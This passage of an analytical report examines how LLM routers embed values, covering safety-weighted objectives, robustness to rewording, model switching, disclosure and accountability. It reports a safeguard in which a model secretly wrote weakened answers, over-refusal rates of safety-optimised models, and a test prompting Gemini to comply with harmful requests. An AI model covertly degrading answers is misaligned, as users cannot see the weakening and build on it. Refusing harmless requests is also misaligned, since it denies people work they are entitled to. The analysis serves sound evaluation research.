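Under the original safeguard, Fable 5 itself wrote the weakened answers, so this wasn't routing, and a label with the model's name would have been accurate without revealing the weakening. Secrecy has one practical advantage, because people can learn from a visible block which requests to rephrase. But a user who doesn't know an answer was weakened may build on it instead of looking for help elsewhere. A legitimate researcher flagged by mistake would have suffered the same harm and had no reason to report the mistake.

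### Adding values to the router's objective

OpenAI and Anthropic both detect a type of content and apply a rule to it. An operator could instead put a value into the formula that the router maximises. The usual objective has one term for quality and one for cost. The authors of *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* split quality into two parts:

$$\hat{Q}(m,q) = (1-w)\,\hat{U}(m,q) + w\,\hat{S}(m,q)$$

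Here $\hat{U}$ is the predicted usefulness of model $m$'s answer to query $q$. $\hat{S}$ is its predicted security, which includes refusing harmful requests, protecting private data and avoiding stereotypes. The weight $w$ is a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the query is security-sensitive. The router, SCRouter, then weighs $\hat{Q}$ against cost, using a setting the operator chooses. It also decides how long the answer may be.

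Suppose two equally priced models could answer the parent. One explains how to read the messages and scores 0.9 for usefulness and 0.3 for security. The other declines and scores 0.4 and 0.95. Their combined scores are

$$0.9 - 0.6w \quad\text{and}\quad 0.4 + 0.55w$$

which are equal when $w$ is about 0.43. Below that the parent gets instructions, and above it a refusal. The outcome depends on whether the classifier thinks a question about a teenager's phone resembles the security queries in its training data.

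The weight is a probability, but the formula uses it as a moral judgment. At $w = 0.3$ the helpful model wins. An operator who thinks that a security failure is five times as bad as an unhelpful answer should increase the weight to

$$\frac{5 \times 0.3}{0.7 + 5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.68$$

and the cautious model then wins. SCRouter's formula in effect sets this factor to one, so it treats the two kinds of failure as equally bad.

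The extra term improved routing mainly on security queries. On a benchmark of 38,869 queries, SCRouter recovered 72.0% of the gap between random choice and a perfect router on security queries, while the best earlier router overall recovered 39.1%. On ordinary queries the difference was small, 52.9% against 49.4%. A single quality score evidently loses a lot of information about security, because models rank differently on security and usefulness. For example, a model that Cisco specialised for security came first of 12 on security and ninth on usefulness.

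What counts as secure depends on the benchmark's labels. For ethics questions, a model scores a point if it matches the dataset's verdict on whether an act is wrong. For harmful requests, it scores a point if a judging model rates the response safe, so a flat refusal easily scores. One coding model's security score peaked with a limit of 120 tokens, while its usefulness kept rising up to about 4,000. A router trained on these labels could learn to send sensitive questions to a cautious model for a short answer. OpenAI wanted people in distress to get nearly the opposite, a model that spends longer thinking.

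The benchmark also has no set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it wouldn't show whether the router had become too strict with them. The classifier recognised 99.6% of security queries from the sources it had trained on, but only 74.2% of those from new sources.

The weight can also come from outside the router. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Frozen LLMs*, built a system that chooses among system prompts (standing instructions that an operator gives a model) and always uses the same model. It scores each prompt as

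$$v \times \text{usefulness} + (1-v) \times \text{safety}$$

The router receives $v$ with each request and can't change it. The value might come from a company's policy, a region's regulations or a setting such as a child-safe mode. With the scores above, the router would favour the instructions for the parent at $v = 0.8$ (0.78 to 0.51) and the refusal at $v = 0.3$ (0.79 to 0.48). This design makes it clear that somebody outside the algorithm has made the value judgment, and allows that judgment to differ between settings.

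Their system also addresses a weakness of routers that rely on similar past queries. Software that compares sentences by meaning can rate "how to make a cake" and "how to make a bomb" as similar. The researchers therefore added features that track risk, and let the router apply what it learned from one group of queries to another only when the two groups showed similar patterns in both usefulness and safety.

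An operator may not want to trade a value against cost at all, and can set a limit instead. Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning*, designed a router that spends as little as possible while satisfying

$$P(F > \epsilon T) \le \delta$$

$F$ is the number of answers, out of $T$, that leave the user dissatisfied. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, at least 90% of the $T$ answers must satisfy the user, with probability at least 95%. The router keeps a running score of how far it has fallen behind this target. A dissatisfied user raises the score by about 0.9 and a satisfied one lowers it by about 0.1, so it takes about nine good answers to offset one bad one. As the score rises, the router gives less weight to cost and more to the chance of satisfying the user. The method needs at least one model whose satisfaction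 rate is known to exceed the target.

In a table comparing routers, Anjarlekar and colleagues list this guarantee under "safety" and note that RouteLLM and FrugalGPT offer neither it nor personalisation. But the limit protects only the user's satisfaction. If a refusal annoys the parent, the router falls behind its satisfaction target and moves toward models that refuse less. To protect the son's privacy, an operator would have to count breaches of a written policy instead of dissatisfied users, and have someone other than the parent judge each answer. Like the conformal gate's limit on violations, this limit applies only to the total, not to each subject.

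### Routing by preference or moral outlook

Some proposals let users or administrators state what they want. *Dynamic LLM Routing and Selection based on User Preferences* (Piskala, Raajaa et al., 2025) describes OptiRoute, a router from the software company Freshworks. Users give a score from 0 to 1 to each of several criteria, including accuracy, speed, cost, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A small model identifies the task's type, subject and complexity, and the router looks for the model whose stored ratings fit best. Few people would want to set so many scores, so OptiRoute also offers ready-made profiles such as "cost-effective" and "ethically-aligned".

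An administrator can set these preferences for a whole group, so the values that count may not be those of the person typing. Whoever writes the "ethically-aligned" profile also decides what ethics means for everyone who selects it. A single harmlessness rating per model is crude too, because a model's refusals can vary widely with the kind of request, as GPT-5.5's did in RefusalBench. A high harmlessness score also doesn't show whether the parent wants a model that protects the son's privacy or one that puts his physical safety first.

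*Arch-Router* (2025) presents a more concrete method, in which users describe types of request in plain language and assign a model to each. A small language model then matches every query to one of the descriptions. An operator could write "advice about children and family conflict" and choose a model after reading several models' answers to such questions. This design suits routers, which recognise topics much better than difficulty. The operator can also correct a bad choice by editing one line, without retraining. But the operator has to know the models' values in advance, and a new version of a model may behave differently.

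*Modular Pluralism* (2024) presents a pool of models built to have different outlooks. The researchers fine-tuned six copies of a small model, Mistral 7B, on news and social media from the American left, centre and right. Each of these "community" models comments on a question. A larger model can then summarise all the comments, pick the one that best fits a value the user has named, or combine the answers in proportion to each group's share of the population.

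For the last method, the probability of an answer is

$$d = \sum_i w_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the probability given community $i$'s comment and $w_i$ is that community's weight. Suppose that three communities say yes to reading the son's messages with probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5, and have weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The combined probability is 0.56. Using a different population, such as parents only or people under 18 as well, would change the weights and possibly the answer.

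The researchers compared picking a comment against ordinary routing, which sends the question to whichever community model seems to fit it best. In one test, the larger model had to judge whether a stated value supports an action, opposes it or could do either. The table shows accuracy averaged over these three labels, so guessing would score about 33%.

| Method | ChatGPT | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
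| Larger model alone | 53.9% | 33.0% |
| Route to one community model | 45.4% | 40.5% |
| Pick from all six comments | 68.7% | 56.0% |

Routing made ChatGPT perform worse than it did with no community model. The same happened when ChatGPT predicted how particular groups of Americans had answered opinion surveys. It scored 53.1% alone, 46.0% with routing and 56.4% with a choice of comments from the community models. A router has to select the relevant outlook from the question alone, while the better method selects from the comments themselves. That method has to run all six small models for every question, which gives up some of the savings of routing. The models are old, and both tests have right answers, so they don't show whether a user asking for advice would feel better represented.

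*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that a system with many outlooks can still merge them into one voice when it presents the result. It suggests showing the outlooks as distinct voices that the user can challenge. The parent might then see one answer in favor of the son's privacy beside another in favor of a parent's right to know. The parent would choose between them instead of the router, but the response would be longer and cost more to produce.

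### Safety routing against one well-chosen model

Using any of these systems is more complicated than sending everything to one model. SCRouter's headline scores compare it with random choice and a perfect router, so they don't show whether it beats a good fixed model. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) tested routers that try to minimise harm against such a model.

Bhatti and Vaddina used published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They counted a response as harmful if either of two judging models had rated it harmful. Their router predicts how likely each model is to respond harmfully to a request and picks the least likely one. In each of five rounds, they trained the router on some categories and tested it on others, because a safety router is most needed for kinds of requests that its builders didn't foresee.

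The researchers compared the router with two baselines that each use a single model throughout. The fair baseline uses the model that did least harm on the training categories, which an operator could identify before deployment. The other is unfair because it uses the model that did least harm on the test categories, which nobody could know in advance. For small pools, the researchers averaged the results over 200 random selections of models.

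| Models in the pool | Unfair baseline | Fair baseline | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The figures are rates of harmful responses. The router appears to fail at every pool size when compared with the unfair baseline. With 44 models, that baseline reaches zero because it can be a different model in each round, and in every round some model happened to produce no harmful response. The safest single model across all 393 requests had a rate of 3.3%.

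The router did slightly better than the fair baseline on average, by 0.7 percentage points with two models and 3.1 with all 44. The median difference was zero. With all 44 models, the router and the baseline used the same model in three of the five rounds, so the whole gain came from the other two rounds.

Almost none of even that gain came from routing. Bhatti and Vaddina used training to set how much the router relied on its prediction for each request and how much on each model's average. With three, five or 44 models, the trained router always relied on the average alone, so it sent every request in a round to one model. With two models, 98.2% of the gain came from choosing a better fixed model. Choosing one model more carefully would have achieved nearly the same result without a router.

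Routing worked when the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests. The router then beat even the unfair baseline at every pool size, by 1.5 to 3.6 points, and often used several models. Its predictions correctly ranked a harmful response against a harmless one 86% of the time, compared with 65% for new categories. Routing could therefore benefit a service whose risky requests rarely change.

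The size of these effects is uncertain. With all 44 models, the unfair baseline's advantage over the fair one was 11.3 points when either judge could count a response as harmful, but only 1.2 points under the GPT judge alone. Requests about copyright also had a large influence. Bhatti and Vaddina compared the two baselines on six other safety datasets as well. Results on only three of the seven datasets met the statistical test they had set in advance, and the effect was large only on the 393 requests. The evidence that a fixed model looks better when it is chosen in hindsight is stronger than any estimate of how much better it looks.

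These results don't show whether ChatGPT's and Claude's systems are worthwhile. A fair test of ChatGPT's routing would compare it with sending every message to the more careful model, and would measure how people in distress fared as well as how often the model broke a rule. For Claude, the natural alternative to routing is to give everyone Opus. That would limit dangerous capabilities as effectively as the fallback does, but users who don't trigger the fallback would lose Fable 5. Anthropic's case for routing depends on avoiding that loss, which a measure of harmful responses doesn't include.

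The same omission affects the choice of a fixed model. Bhatti and Vaddina found that the least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. If the median model refused 10% of harmless requests, this one would refuse about 16%, or 6,200 more refusals per 100,000 harmless requests. An operator who replaced a router with this model would apply its stricter standard to every user and subject.

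## Whether users and evaluators can tell which model answered

A fixed model, even a strict one, applies roughly the same norms whenever a person uses it. A router can switch that person to a model with different norms when they reword a question or just continue a conversation, and they may have no way to tell that the model changed.

### Rewording a question

A two-model router compares a predicted score with a threshold, so the wording of a borderline question can decide which model answers. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and a parent's question about reading a son's messages "without him knowing" scores 0.51, so the strong model answers. If the parent had written "secretly" instead, the question might have scored 0.49 and gone to the weak model.

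Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026), in *When is Routing Meaningful?*, measured how often rewording changes a router's choice. They made five variants of each query: one with typos, one with synonyms, one with different syntax, a full paraphrase, and one with irrelevant remarks added. A router's robustness on a query $q$ is the share of variants $q_1, \dots, q_5$ that go to the same model as the original:

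$$\rho(q) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \mathbf{1}\big[\pi(q_j) = \pi(q)\big]$$

Here $\pi(q)$ is the model the router picks, and the bracket is 1 if the two picks match and 0 if they don't. One of the routers was a language model that read descriptions of the 11 models in the pool and chose one. It made the same choice for 59% to 62% of variants, depending on the type of change. A random choice would match 9% of the time. Typos changed the choice about as often as full paraphrases did.

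*RouterArena* used a similar measure to compare routers. It used GPT-4o to alter 420 queries by paraphrasing them, changing their grammatical structure, replacing words with synonyms or adding typos. The table shows how often some of the routers chose the same model after these changes.

| Router | Same model after rewording |
|---|---|
| vLLM Semantic Router (open source) | 35% |
| Azure Model Router (Microsoft) | 54% |
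| Not Diamond (commercial) | 56% |
| Nearest-neighbour router | 83% |
| GraphRouter (academic) | 94% |
| RouteLLM | 100% |

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary users, because the researchers told GPT-4o to make the changes extreme. A high score isn't necessarily good either, since a router that always picks the same model scores 100%. RouteLLM may have picked the same model almost every time, since its accuracy in the comparison was 47.0%, the same as Mixtral 8x7B alone, the weak model Ong and colleagues originally used. Kassem and colleagues had found that a few words about maths or code could very easily redirect RouteLLM's matrix-factorisation router.

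*OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial router that chooses among ten models, including ones from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Paraphrasing a prompt changed the router's choice 16.7% of the time, which Bao and colleagues attribute mostly to narrow gaps between the top models' scores. The same router scored only 22.62 for robustness on RouterArena, which would mean that about three-quarters of its choices changed. Bao and colleagues don't explain the difference, though RouterArena's harsher rewording may account for some of it.

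They also tested a simple remedy in which the router picks the model with the higher average in training whenever the two best models' scores are within 0.02 of each other. This cut the rate of changed choices to 2.4% and lowered the router's overall score by about 0.86 points, from 72.08. A less obvious drawback is that the rule gives near-ties to whichever model is better on average, even though the answers in those cases may differ mainly in their values.

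Suppose the parent dislikes the first answer and tries three rewordings. If each has an independent 16.7% chance of going to a different model from the original, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.167)^3 \approx 0.42$$

or 42%, compared with 7% under the tie-break rule. In practice the changes are likely to be concentrated in borderline questions, so a few questions would move often and most would rarely move. Someone who keeps rewording a request until a model agrees may therefore be trying several models without realising it. A single model can also change its answer when the wording changes, so routing adds to an inconsistency that already exists.

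### Changing model during a conversation

Some routers choose a model afresh for every message. In their November 2026 work on conversations, Xue and colleagues tested how much those choices depend on earlier messages. They called a turn context-dependent if removing the earlier turns lowered the quality score by at least 3 points on a scale of 1 to 10. By this measure, 58.7% of turns in their WildChat test data were context-dependent, so a router that reads only the latest message misses important information more often than not.

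Xue and colleagues' own router takes the conversation as input and learns how much of it to use for each message. It also accounts for the cost of switching models, which often favours staying with the same one. A provider can store its processing of the earlier conversation and charge less to reuse it. At the prices the researchers cite, Claude Sonnet costs $3.00 per million new input tokens but $0.30 per million stored ones. If Sonnet has already processed 20,000 tokens of a conversation, reusing them costs $0.006. A model with a lower list price of $1.00 per million new tokens would have to process them from scratch for $0.02, more than three times as much.

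This discount can make a service's values more consistent by accident. It also gives the first message a lot of influence over which model answers later ones. If the parent opens with a question about phone plans, a cheap model may answer it and then keep answering when the conversation turns to the son's private messages. Xue and colleagues measured quality and cost, so their results don't show how often switching models changes the moral advice a person gets.

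When the model changes, the new one has to continue from replies that another model wrote. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested all 72 possible switches among nine models. In each test, one model wrote every reply except the last, which another model wrote. The study compared these conversations with ones in which the second model had written every reply.

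On a three-turn test in which each message adds checkable instructions, such as a word limit, switching models changed the success rate by −8 to +13 percentage points. The largest gain came when GPT-5 nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the largest loss came when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5 nano. Eighteen of the 72 switches had a statistically significant effect, compared with about four expected by chance.

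On a second test, with questions about a passage, the new model sometimes stayed consistent with earlier answers instead of checking the passage again. Something similar could happen with moral advice. If one model has explained how to install a monitoring app, the next may treat the decision to monitor the son as settled, even if it would have objected if asked first. This is a guess, because Khraishi and colleagues scored only correctness and instruction-following.

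### What a user can find out

A person's subscription can determine which model they get before any router processes the question. In ChatGPT, GPT-6 runs on Sol for Plus and higher plans and on Luna for Free and Go, as Engadget's *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* also reported. If one of the son's parents pays for Plus and the other uses the free plan, they can type the same question into the same app and get answers from different models.

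Before GPT-6, TechRadar's *ChatGPT n'utilise pas une seule IA* reported that ChatGPT's main menu offered Plus subscribers three modes, Instant, Thinking and Pro, instead of named models. ChatGPT could run different models within one mode, and could also switch models when a user reached a usage limit. Users could select older models or turn off automatic switching in the settings, but TechRadar said most people never open the settings.

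Asking a chatbot which model it is isn't a reliable way to find out. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested this by searching models' answers for the names of model families and developers. Models given a hidden instruction to claim another identity usually did so, though some occasionally contradicted it. Even honest answers didn't distinguish between different sizes of model within a family, so a user whose question had gone to the cheaper of two Llama models would learn only that a Llama model had answered.

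Specialists with direct access to a model can identify it more reliably. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a way to identify a model by comparing its one-word answers with those of known models. Of 96 endpoints (addresses at which software can reach a model), 92 matched the model they claimed to offer, which suggests that most of the tested providers label their models correctly. But a router would handle each test question separately and could send it to a different model from the one that advised the parent. The method would then identify the models that the router uses for one-word questions.

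Models are also harder to identify from their writing after a switch partway through a conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tested programs that recognise models by their writing. When Claude Haiku wrote every reply in a conversation that was supposed to come from Claude Sonnet, a program detected the substitution 87% of the time. When Sonnet wrote the earlier replies and Haiku took over, detection fell to 54%. The program also wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of Sonnet's own replies. Training it on conversations with switches raised detection only to 62%.

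Detection fell much less for some pairs of models, dropping only from 97% to 94% when Luna replaced Sol. An ordinary user has no detection program and usually no second conversation to compare. If a new model picks up the old one's style but gives different advice about a teenager's privacy, a parent may notice the change in advice without suspecting that the model changed.

### Why testing each model isn't enough

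A company could test every model in its pool and publish the results, but it wouldn't know what its users get unless it also knew which questions go to which model, as the earlier refusal calculation showed. The share of each topic's questions that goes to each model is a reasonable guide if each model behaves similarly across the questions within a topic.

The format of a test can also change the route. RouterArena gives a sample prompt that asks which option best follows an ethical theory and requires the answer as a letter inside a typesetting command common in maths benchmarks. A router might treat this prompt as maths. The parent's worried message is also about ethics, but it has no options or typesetting, so it could go to another model. To find out how a service handles messages like the parent's, an evaluator has to send it similar ones.

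Existing measures of variety in a pool of models can also miss differences in values. Huot and colleagues represent each model by a list of its scores on test questions, then calculate how similar the lists are. They found that fewer than ten models captured most of the variety in a pool of 112. But the scores recorded only whether answers were correct. The method would treat two models with identical scores as identical, even if one refused every question about monitoring children and the other answered them all. An evaluator could apply the same method to lists of refusals or moral verdicts.

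Even an accurate model name may not be enough to predict how a model will respond. In June 2026, a researcher sent 100 harmful requests to the model listed under the name Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both directly through Google and through the intermediary OpenRouter. Both routes received the same prompts at the same time, with instructions to help even with harmful requests. According to a panel of 11 judging models, the answers complied with 57% of requests sent through OpenRouter and 12% of those sent directly through Google.

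Both routes refused nearly all of the most dangerous requests, such as those about explosives. Almost all of the gap came from less extreme subjects, including fraud, piracy and misinformation. When the researcher ran two copies of the test through OpenRouter at the same time, both compliance rates were about 19%, so the testing method did not seem to create the gap.

The behaviour also changed over time. OpenRouter's responses listed a dated version of the model, which a customer might reasonably expect to stay the same. In five runs over twelve days, the compliance rates under that label were 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and 19%. With 100 prompts, the difference between 35% and 39% could easily be chance, but the drop from 57% to 19% is about six times its standard error and so very unlikely to be chance.

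The first two runs both produced 57% compliance, but 36 of the 100 decisions changed between them. The model must have refused 18 requests that it had answered the first time and answered 18 that it had refused. An evaluator who looked only at the totals would have seen no change, even though more than a third of people sending these requests would have got the opposite response.

The researcher presents this result as proof of what can happen, not of how common it is. The test covered one model name, one intermediary and 100 prompts, mostly with a single answer per prompt in each run. It also doesn't show that the two routes used different models, because different hidden instructions, other settings or the way OpenRouter passed on the requests could explain the gap. The result still matters for routers because a log with the right model names might not be enough to reproduce what users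 received.

Evaluators therefore need to test a routed service through its router, using several wordings of each question and conversations of realistic length. They should record the model, provider, instructions, filters and date for every answer. Khraishi and colleagues similarly recommend recording which model wrote each turn. They also suggest replaying old conversations through a new model before changing to it, to find harmful switches. An operator could use these replays to compare refusals and moral advice as well as correctness. The tests would need to be repeated regularly, because a new price, threshold or model version can change the results.

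### Who could answer for the values delivered

Companies usually play three roles in producing a routed answer, though one company can fill more than one. OpenAI fills all three in ChatGPT.

| | Controls | May not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Training, written standards, new versions | Which questions a router sends to its model |
| Router operator | The pool, the quality measure, the threshold | Why a model refuses, or who the users are |
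| Application builder | The choice of router, instructions to the model, what users see | Which model answered, if the router hides it |

A company that hosts another company's model can also add filters or instructions, as the experiment with Gemini suggests. The router's operator controls how often the router picks each model. The model's maker and host mostly control how often it refuses. The builder can affect both by limiting the pool of models or changing the instructions.

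An invented example shows why it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. Two models each receive half of a service's questions on some subject and refuse 20% of them. One maker then releases a stricter version that refuses 60%. If the router's shares stay the same, users' refusal rate doubles to 40%. If the router treats refusals as failures and cuts the stricter model's share to 10%, the rate is only

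$$0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.24$$

The maker has changed its standard, but the router has undone most of the effect. The maker can say that its model is cautious and the operator can say that it only optimised for quality, and both would be telling the truth.

The router operator is best placed to answer for the overall mix of values, because only it controls what share of questions each model gets and can normally log every routing choice. The maker should still answer for what its model does with the questions it receives. An application builder that gives family advice also has a duty to check how the whole service handles questions like the parent's, since the operator and the maker may not know that parents use it. This division of responsibility fails if the operator keeps its routing choices secret from the builder.

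### What routers disclose and what the law requires

The services described earlier differ in what they disclose. Snowflake names the model for every request, and Claude names it when a flagged request is switched to another model. ChatGPT's policy during its 2025 routing tests was to name the model if a user asked. Sakana AI's Fugu presents its whole pool of models as one model.

Secrecy also limits outside research. RouterArena measured how consistently the Azure and Not Diamond routers chose models, but its leaderboard has no such figure for GPT-5. It explains that some commercial routers return an answer without revealing which model they chose, making several measurements impossible.

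No law in force appears to require a chatbot to name the model that wrote each answer. The EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but they can comply without naming the model. A company that sold access to one named model and secretly used another might break general rules against misleading customers. Those rules protect users less when a service promises only to choose a model automatically.

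### A common standard or a visible choice of model

One response is that users don't need to know which model answered if every model in the pool follows the same written standard. This argument has some merit. As TechRadar acknowledges, most people don't want to study a list of models to get an answer. The parent can't learn from the name "Luna" how the model treats a fifteen-year-old's privacy. A published rule on requests to monitor teenagers would be more useful, especially if the company tested it through the router.

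Written rules leave many answers open. In Zhang and colleagues' sample of hard cases, OpenAI's models sometimes gave very different answers that all followed the company's rules. A rule against helping with illegal surveillance would still allow one model to recommend a legal monitoring app to a parent and another to argue against using it. To write more detailed rules, a company would have to decide many moral questions on which reasonable parents disagree.

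A common standard is even harder to apply when the models come from several companies. The operator can give every model the same instructions, but it can't retrain a closed model or remove its provider's filters. Instructions also don't change some refusals, as RefusalBench found with two Claude models. An operator that promises a common standard may therefore have to drop some models or block their use on certain subjects.

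The other response is to show users the model's name and let them stay with the one they choose. Users who can see the name can connect a change in advice with a change of model, report problems accurately and try the question again. Researchers can then combine many of these reports. Users don't all need to understand the differences between models for this to help, and adding a small label takes almost no effort.

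Letting people fix a model costs more, though perhaps not much if few do it. In the earlier example with GPT-6 prices, a router with a threshold of 0.7 spent $1,680 on a million queries, compared with $7,000 for sending them all to Sol. If users with typical queries fixed Sol for 5% of the traffic, the total would be

$$0.95 \times \$1{,}680 + 0.05 \times \$7{,}000 = \$1{,}946$$

or about 16% more. The operator could charge for the option, but then only people who pay would get consistency. A cheaper compromise is to keep one model for a whole conversation unless the user agrees to a change, which would also make use of the discount on stored text.

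Keeping users on a fixed model has limits too. Providers update and retire models, and the Gemini experiment shows that behaviour can change even when the version label stays the same. Some people will also choose a model because it flatters them, which is a reason to keep an exception for emergencies.

A common standard is enough for conduct that the company has specified and tested through the router, such as refusing to help with a violent crime. It isn't enough for the parent's question, where several answers comply with the rules and which one the parent gets depends on the model. For questions like that, users should at least be able to see which model answered and ask a different model.
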